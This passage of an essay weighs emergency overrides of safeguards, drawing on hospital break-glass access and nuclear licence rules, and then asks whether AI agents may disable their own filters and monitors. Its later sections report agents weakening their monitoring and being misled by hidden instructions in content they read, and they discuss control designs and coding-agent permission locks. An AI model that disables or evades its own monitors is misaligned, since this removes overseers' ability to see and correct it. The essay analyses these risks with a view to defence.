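| Immediate access, review after an hour | $500 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Approval first, then review after an hour | $4,600 | $4,900 | $6,500 |

On these numbers, immediate access with review is always cheaper than approval alone, because the approver lets a fifth of the wrong requests through and each of those lasts six hours. Requiring approval as well as review saves money only if H is more than $56,250, six times the earlier threshold.

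But this comparison is unfair to the approver, who makes mistakes while the reviewer makes none. In a real company the same person might do either job. Suppose this person needs half an hour to read the evidence and spots 80% of the wrong requests, whether they read it before the bypass or during it. The only difference is whether the safeguard is on or off during that half hour. Keeping it on is better when

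(1 − p) × q × H > p × F,

which means H has to be above $112,500. The reading time has dropped out of the formula, since a slower reader raises the cost of both arrangements in the same proportion. If the same person will read the evidence either way, their slowness isn't a reason to prefer one order over the other.

In the invented AI service, the broken filter blocks about 416 legitimate requests an hour, and turning it off lets through 3.75 extra harmful ones. By the same formula, the engineers should turn the filter off before review unless one harmful request is at least as bad as losing about 1,250 legitimate ones. If the harmful requests are for insulting jokes, they should probably turn it off and have the reviewer check the decision afterwards. The answer changes if the operator's most likely mistake is to take a wave of attacks for a broken filter. If ten times as many harmful requests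 arrive in those cases, the threshold falls from 1,250 to about 125.

### Optimistic security

Access controls usually refuse anything not permitted in advance. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, objected that security systems rarely account for the risks of refusing access. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compared too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs.

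Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system with "optimistic" controls, which allowed an action on the assumption that the user had a good reason for it. Administrators could then audit the action and repair the system if the assumption was wrong. Povey also kept the usual "pessimistic" controls, so an organisation could choose which actions to allow on trust.

Emergency access with later review depends on being able to repair the damage. An administrator can restore an earlier copy of a file that someone wrongly changed, but can't undo the harm when someone reads a file they had no right to see. Yet hospitals use emergency access largely for reading patients' records. They accept the risk because, as Lillian Røstad's thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains, care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and in a crisis getting the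 information matters more than privacy.

US law is similar. The Federal Register's *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003) introduced national rules for protecting electronic health information, including its availability. Under the access-control rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), a hospital must restrict records to authorised people and programs, but it must also have a procedure for getting necessary information in an emergency. This procedure is "required", whereas automatic logoff is only "addressable", so a hospital can use an alternative if it has good reason. A hospital whose access controls kept doctors from necessary records in an emergency would therefore be breaking a security rule.

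Hospitals have some freedom in how they provide emergency access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions for break-glass access: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later.

NIST has gradually made its advice on overrides more specific. In an earlier version of its catalogue of security controls, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement*, it only suggested considering a "controlled, audited, and manual override" for emergencies. In the fourth revision, shown in csf.tools' *AC-3*, it made "audited override" a separate control and told organisations to define when people could use it. In the fifth, shown in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, it also told them to define who may use it. Its examples of when an override might be needed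 are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organisation's critical work.

NIST lists this override in the same family of controls as dual authorisation, and organisations have to decide for themselves which one suits each safeguard.

Some security specialists think emergency access should need approval. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that accounts with permanent emergency powers often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to fix, citing a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used an account with elevated access. It proposes emergency accounts that have no powers until several people approve a request, with an immediate alert to the security team whenever someone uses one.

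Requiring several approvers would make a stolen password much less useful, but it would also bring back the delay that emergency access is meant to avoid. Finding several approvers at three in the morning could take longer than finding one. The immediate alert seems the better part of the proposal, because it brings the review forward without holding up the operator.

### When the exception becomes routine

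In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's patient-record system. The system gave staff access according to their roles, and emergency access let them override the limits if they gave a reason. The study found that staff used emergency access too often, and too widely, for it to count as an exception.

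*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures for a Norwegian study, probably the same one. About 45% of users had used the override, and staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records with it.

Such heavy use may be legitimate. If a nurse moves to another ward and the system still lists the old one, the nurse may need the override for every patient. But legitimate overrides make the improper ones very hard to find. Suppose staff override the limits 50,000 times and 500 of those are snooping. A reviewer who reads 1,000 entries chosen at random will read about ten of the 500, so an employee thinking of looking up a neighbour faces only a 2% chance that the entry will be read.

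The reviewer may not recognise those ten either. Røstad and Edsberg found that many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a ready-made list, and concluded that the hospital could not feasibly audit such a large log for misuse. So the hospital kept the log that emergency access requires but could not review it properly.

Some of the reasons were still useful because they showed what staff needed and how the hospital might provide it without an override. In the nurse's case, the hospital could update the ward list promptly. Røstad and Edsberg thought more detailed, better structured logs could help reduce the need for exceptions. Similarly, if a company's engineers disable the same AI filter rule every week, fixing the rule is more useful than reviewing each decision to disable it.

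Software can do some of the review of access logs. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) note in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week. At one minute per record, reviewing them all by hand would take about 1,670 full-time reviewers. Hospitals tended to check the log only after a complaint, or to watch the records of well-known patients.

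Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for an innocent explanation of each access in the hospital's own data, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), it could explain over 94% of accesses. At Michigan's volume, the remaining 6% would be up to 240,000 records a week, and reviewing them at a minute each would take about 100 people working full time. An explained access can also be improper, since a doctor with an appointment may look at more than the appointment requires. The same review found that early work on such tools focused on single providers and lacked validated measures of how well the tools detect misuse.

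Bypasses of an AI filter should be much easier to review because there are far fewer of them. A company that turns its filter off 12 times a year can read every entry carefully. But if it let thousands of customers override individual refusals, its log would soon resemble the hospital's.

### The rule for nuclear reactors

The US rule on emergencies at nuclear reactors is older than Povey's prototype and much stricter than the practice at the Norwegian hospital. A reactor's licence contains technical specifications, which are detailed operating limits and procedures for keeping the plant safe. In the early 1980s, a company running a reactor was not allowed to depart from them under any circumstances.

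The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 1982) proposed to change this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. One lesson concerned the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen pressure to force water into a reactor that is losing its coolant. Once the water has gone, nitrogen can follow it into the core, so operators may need to shut off this safety component to protect the reactor. The technical specifications prohibited this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing.

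The NRC gave other examples. Several pieces of equipment might fail together and make the written procedures conflict. A routine safety test might fall due during an emergency, and doing it could distract the crew or take out of service equipment they needed.

The resulting rule is part of the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, in paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54. A company may depart from its licence if:

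- there is an emergency, and the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
- no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent;
- the action is reasonable;
- a licensed senior operator, at least, approves it before anyone acts.

So the rule combines approval with later review, and avoids most of the delay by keeping the approver nearby. Another paragraph requires someone with a senior operator's licence to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. In the model, cutting the approval time from 30 minutes to one minute would reduce the threshold for H from $9,375 to about $313 an hour. An AI company could similarly put a trained safety reviewer on each shift, though a small company might struggle to pay for it.

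The senior operator works for the plant, so this approval isn't independent of production. A review group had recommended that the most senior NRC staff available also agree to each departure. The NRC rejected this, arguing that there would be no time, that the staff on site might not be qualified to judge, and that asking them would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. The argument is more persuasive because the NRC was arguing against giving itself more power.

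The NRC planned to review each departure afterwards instead. The company would have to telephone the NRC before acting if there was time, and otherwise as soon as possible. The NRC said it might ask for a written explanation, but would punish a violation only if the company had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It had noticed that companies were reluctant to break their licences even when safety required it. Punishing every decision that turned out badly would probably have made them reluctant again.

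Lenient review has a drawback too, because operators may start to treat the exception as routine. The NRC expected companies to use the rule rarely, and the strict conditions help limit its use. However, the agency admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify and no standard for deciding when to punish a company, and it asked the public for suggestions.

There was also some confusion about who could approve a departure. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had wanted a senior operator to decide because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. But the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available, and that they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one.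 A manager can therefore decide without the training that Gilinsky thought essential, and may be more concerned about production than the operator is. Companies can require both the manager and the operator to agree, which seems wiser if both are in the room.

The rule for reactor operators covers only actions that protect the public, so a company could not use it to keep selling electricity. Most bypasses of an AI filter would fail the same test, because the engineers could protect the public by stopping the service. A bypass might pass if ambulance crews relied on the service for advice about overdoses and the filter began blocking every question about drugs. Companies that want emergency access to avoid losing money are asking for much broader permission than reactor operators have.

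### Harm that review cannot undo

A review can end a bypass, but any harm already done may be permanent. At Bayer's plant, the vessel exploded more than 18 hours after an operator opened the feed valve by hand, so a review during the day shift might have prevented the deaths. On the steam train near Wootton Bassett, the crew needed the automatic protection system about a minute after they had stopped it from applying the brakes, which was too soon for any later review to help.

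With an AI model, much of the harm may come from a single answer. If the filter is off for ten minutes and someone obtains working code for breaking into a hospital's network, turning the filter back on doesn't delete their copy. If the cost model puts all the harm from a wrong bypass at the start, requiring approval first is worthwhile when that harm exceeds $56,250, however quickly the review follows. Most companies would value a harm that could kill people far above that, so they should either get approval first or stop the service.

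### People who have nothing to fear from a review

Later review also works partly by deterrence, which requires the log to identify the right person. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national auditor, examined four of the country's hospital trusts and found that staff at two of them had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. If a nurse opens a record under a colleague's name, the reviewer will question the wrong person. The auditor also found that the trusts did not systematically check what access their staff had.

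Later review is unlikely to deter an intruder using a stolen account, or an anonymous customer of an AI service who can open another account after losing the first. It is more likely to deter a reactor company, because the regulator knows who the company is and can take action against its licence.

Emergency access is therefore safer to grant to people the organisation has already identified and can penalise. This could help with the complaint that AI filters block defenders in the middle of an attack. A provider could lift some restrictions for a known customer for a few hours and review the work the same day, rather than making the customer wait days for a decision. It would still have to refuse the most dangerous requests, because losing an account is a small penalty for somebody planning a serious attack.

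### If nobody reads the log

West Coast Railways had recorder data that could have revealed its crews' misuse of the bypass valve, but didn't routinely check it. Any organisation can let reviews lapse, because a missed review usually has no immediate consequence. In the model, if nobody carries out the review, emergency access leads to exactly the same losses as letting the operator act alone.

An expiry time gives some protection even if no one reads the log. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), an emergency request for health records produces a signed digital token that specifies which information the clinician may see and for how long. The record system enforces both limits. If a filter's bypass expired after two hours, an unjustified bypass would last a third as long as in the model.

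A two-hour limit would also end justified bypasses, so the company could let engineers turn the filter off for two hours on their own authority, alert someone outside their team at once, and require that person's approval to keep it off longer. If the approver again stops 80% of the wrong bypasses, this costs less than getting approval first unless H exceeds $28,125 an hour. If the approver ignores the alert, the filter comes back on and starts blocking legitimate requests again, so the engineers have a strong reason to make sure the review happens.

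## Whether AI agents may change their own safeguards

Companies use AI agents to write code and run services, so an agent, rather than a human engineer, may now be the one turning off a broken filter. Because many of the safeguards around these agents are code or settings, an agent with an engineer's access may be able to change the monitor that watches it or the rule that makes it ask a person before acting. People disagree about whether an agent should ever have that power.

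The main argument for letting agents change their own safeguards is speed. If the filter in the invented AI service breaks at 3 a.m. and the engineer on duty needs half an hour to wake up and read the evidence, the service blocks about 208 legitimate requests in the meantime. An agent could read a sample of the blocked requests and turn off the faulty rule within a minute or two. It could also do tasks that tired people skip, such as logging the bypass.

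Monitors make mistakes too. OpenAI runs one that checks how developers' agents behave and can stop some conversations automatically, but the company warns that it may "flag legitimate activity". If such a monitor broke overnight and stopped every job it watched, an agent able to repair it could save hours of work.

An AI agent has something like the operator's conflict of interest, because it is told to finish a task and a safeguard may prevent it from doing so. An agent also reads web pages and files written by strangers, and some of these contain hidden instructions. If the agent can turn off its own safeguards, anyone who can mislead it may be able to turn them off too. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once, whereas engineers on a shift might disagree with each other.

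It is particularly bad for an agent to control its own monitor, because turning the monitor off also removes the evidence people would use to notice that it was off. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two internal agents had weakened their monitoring during routine coding work. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

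### Tighten freely, loosen with permission

One compromise lets software tighten or restore a safeguard by itself but requires outside authority to loosen one. An agent could stop a suspicious job, give up one of its own tools or turn a filter back on when a bypass expires, but it could not extend the bypass or approve its own request for a new one.

The asymmetry exists because the two mistakes have different consequences. If an agent wrongly tightens a filter, customers complain and someone can undo the change. If it wrongly loosens one, the harm may be permanent and nobody may notice it for weeks.

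The rule still lets the agent do something useful at 3 a.m. If an update introduced the fault, the agent can go back to the last approved filter. If that doesn't help, it could switch to the simpler reserve filter. But the reserve catches fewer harmful requests than even the faulty filter, so switching to it loosens the safeguard, and someone has to have approved that in advance.

It isn't always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. An old filter may have known weaknesses, and a rewritten rule may block more malware but less fraud. A cautious company would treat any unclear change as a loosening.

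Tightening safeguards can also do a lot of damage. If the agent mistook a busy night for an attack and blocked everything for eight hours, it would reject about 33,300 legitimate requests. An attacker might provoke this deliberately. Since only people can reverse the agent's changes, small restrictions that are each reasonable could also add up and leave the service barely usable. The agent should therefore have a limit on how far it can tighten safeguards, and people should get an alert whenever it does.

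### The SAGE design

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, sets out a design from July 2026 that builds in the asymmetric rule. It controls which releases of an AI system may run, where a release is a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. The process works like this:

1. The company writes a manifest, a file that identifies the exact release. The manifest records the measured risk in areas such as cyberattacks and the limit for each, any unresolved problems, the arrangements for monitoring and an expiry date.
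2. Independent security and safety approvers sign the manifest digitally. Any later change to the file makes their signatures invalid.
3. Before the release goes live, the system checks the signatures, the date, the risk limits and whether the software matches the manifest. A single failed check keeps the release offline.
4. While the release runs, an automatic controller can lower usage limits, disable tools, switch to a signed fallback or restore an approved version. It "cannot approve itself, change thresholds, or authorize disclosure".
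5. If the release changes materially or the manifest expires, the release loses its permission to run until the company evaluates it again and gets new signatures.

If an agent made the invented service's filter less sensitive, the settings would no longer match the signed manifest, so the altered release would have to stop. To turn off a rule properly, the company would need to prepare a release without it and get both signatures. That could take far too long during an outage, which is a good reason to sign a few likely fallbacks beforehand.

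When a SAGE manifest expires, the release itself has to stop, so a forgotten renewal could take down a healthy service. A refinery's bypass permit also has an expiry date, but that date is meant to end only the bypass.

SAGE is mostly a proposal. Eslamimehr used PRISM, a program that checks every state a model system can reach, on two very small models. The one for releases has eight states and eleven transitions. In it, a release goes live only if it meets every requirement, each breach leads to containment or a return to an earlier version, and an expired release becomes inactive. This shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but a real server might have a way around them that the model leaves out. The threat analysis also excludes attackers who trick the approvers.

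The signing and rollback services exist only as specifications. Eslamimehr sent 84 test cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and measured how they answered harmful and harmless requests. The models had no tools, and no agent tried to change a safeguard, so we don't know how well the controls would work against an agent that tried.

### What an organisation can lock in a coding agent

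Two widely used coding agents already have parts of the asymmetric rule. Anthropic's Claude Code has permission modes that determine what it can do without asking. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Bypass mode skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments. Three other modes let the agent edit files freely, plan without editing, or use only tools approved in advance.

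In OpenAI's Codex, an approval policy determines when the agent asks for permission, and a separate sandbox mode determines what it can reach. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how administrators list the values they allow for each setting. For example, they can rule out the policy of never asking and the mode that gives full access to the computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
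| What an organisation can lock | It can disable auto mode and bypass mode | It can exclude approval policies and sandbox modes |
| Who can unlock it | An Owner or Primary Owner of the organisation's account, or an administrator of the machine if the policy is stored there | The organisation's administrators |
| What happens on a new machine if the online policy fails to load | By default, the agent starts without that policy, but the organisation can make it refuse to start | The agent starts without that policy |

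GitHub added a similar lock for its Copilot agent in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), administrators can stop the agent from automatically skipping permission prompts.

In both Claude Code and Codex, some settings can only get stricter as they pass down from the organisation to the developer. If an organisation using Claude Code caps how much effort the model may spend on a task, a developer can lower the cap but not raise it. In Codex, an administrator's rule about a command can require a prompt or forbid the command, but can't allow it. If several rules apply, Codex applies the strictest.

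An organisation's control over these settings has gaps, though. Anthropic lets developers add their own rules for what Claude Code may do without asking, unless the organisation locks that option too. In auto mode, a developer's exception can override some of the organisation's blocks, so an absolute ban needs a separate "deny" rule. A developer who administers their own machine can edit a policy stored on it. Anthropic warns that the online version's settings are "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because users of unmanaged devices can get around them without special access.

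The starting behaviour in the last row of the table is fail-open. It keeps developers working when the network is down, but a new machine may then run without the bypass lock when nobody is checking. An organisation that cares about the lock should probably make Claude Code refuse to start in that case, or install the policy on each machine.

These locks restrict the agent as well as the developer. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, the program around the model, enforces the permission rules, so telling the model to ignore them has no effect. By default, the auto mode classifier also blocks attempts to change production feature flags, disable automated checks on code or alter the agent's own permissions. This follows the principle of keeping a switch outside what it protects, but only if the agent isn't working with an Owner's password.

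### Failing the task

Microsoft has proposed building a similar rule into the model's own behaviour. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) ranks human control above finishing a task and says a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

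An organisation can use both a lock and a trained habit of this kind. The habit could help in situations that nobody anticipated when writing the settings, but it is less dependable than a lock, because training can fail in ways that nobody notices until an unusual case arises.

The draft rule also has a drawback, since a user whose task fails gets nothing. But if the agent reports which safeguard stopped it, people can repair that safeguard or grant an exception.

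### Automatic review and safety cases

After its October report, OpenAI turned to automatic review of changes that could weaken monitoring. It also aims to have a safety case for every kind of workload, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. Each safety case would state what monitoring the work needs.

Automatic review is a natural response, because agents make far more changes than people could read. In its own set-up, OpenAI sends Codex's requests for approval to an automatic reviewer and requires the agent to work inside a sandbox. Anthropic has taken a similar approach with Claude Code's auto mode. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company spent several months testing whether the mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The comparison is sensible because people tire of prompts, much as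 doctors tire of drug alerts.

However, an AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both use the same model. Eslamimehr gives a formula for this problem in groups of detectors. If there is a probability g that something makes them all fail together, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that every one misses a danger can be as high as

g + (1 − g) × (the product of their separate miss rates).

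Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of improper changes. If they were independent, both would miss 1%. With a 5% chance of a shared failure, that could rise to almost 6%, and a third reviewer with the same miss rate would only lower it to about 5.1%. A different kind of reviewer would help more, such as a simple program that rejects any change to a monitor's settings unless a person has signed it.

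A reviewer also needs to know which safeguards a job requires. If nobody has decided whether a coding job needs a monitor, the reviewer has to guess whether removing it matters. A safety case would settle this beforehand if it named the monitor, much as the refinery at Port Arthur keeps a database of compensating measures.

### When an instruction counts as permission

Suppose a manager tells an agent to get the service working again, and the agent does so by turning off the filter. The manager asked for the service to be restored, but it is much less clear whether they authorised turning off the filter to do it.

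People infer permission all the time. Someone who asks a plumber to replace a tap has also agreed to have the water off for a while, even if neither mentions it. Delegating anything would be very tedious without such inferences. If a safeguard blocks an agent 200 times a week, and the agent's owner would agree to a bypass in 190 of those cases, an agent that always asks will interrupt the owner 200 times, and the owner may soon approve requests without considering them.

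But the plumber's customer knows the water will be off and is the one who goes without it. A manager who asks for a quick repair may not know that a particular monitor exists, and the people it protects may be strangers. Inferred permission therefore seems reasonable only if the bypass is an obvious part of the task and the person giving the instruction bears the risk. Disabling a content filter or a misuse monitor will usually fail the second condition.

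Anthropic is fairly strict about what counts as user approval in Claude Code's auto mode. "General requests don't count as explicit intent", so asking Claude Code to clean up a code repository doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work. The user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. Approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user says.

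The table applies a similar standard to the invented service, assuming that the person speaking has authority over the filter.

| Instruction | Does it permit the agent to turn off rule 12? |
| --- | --- |
| "Get the service working again." | No, because it gives a goal without mentioning the filter |
| "You can change the filter if you need to." | No, because it doesn't name the rule or the change |
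| "Turn off rule 12." | Yes, but it doesn't say for how long |
| "Turn off rule 12 for all customers until 4 a.m." | Yes, and a timer can restore the rule at 4 a.m. |

The third instruction shows why approval for a single action isn't enough for a safety toggle. A force-push ends once it happens, but a filter stays off until something turns it back on, so permission to disable a safeguard needs an end time as well as a name. The asymmetric rule makes the end time easy to enforce, because software can restore the filter without anyone's permission.

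Restrictions can be much vaguer than permissions. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. However, Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message containing the restriction, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

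A precisely worded instruction also can't give an agent authority that the speaker lacks. If a company's separation of duties prevents an engineer from disabling the filter alone, the engineer shouldn't be able to do it by instructing an agent. The agent would have to pass the request to the second approver and wait. For routine cases, the company could avoid the wait by approving a narrow bypass in advance, such as letting the agent turn off one low-risk rule for up to an hour if that rule blocks more than a set share of requests. The agent would then be acting within limits that people set before anything broke.
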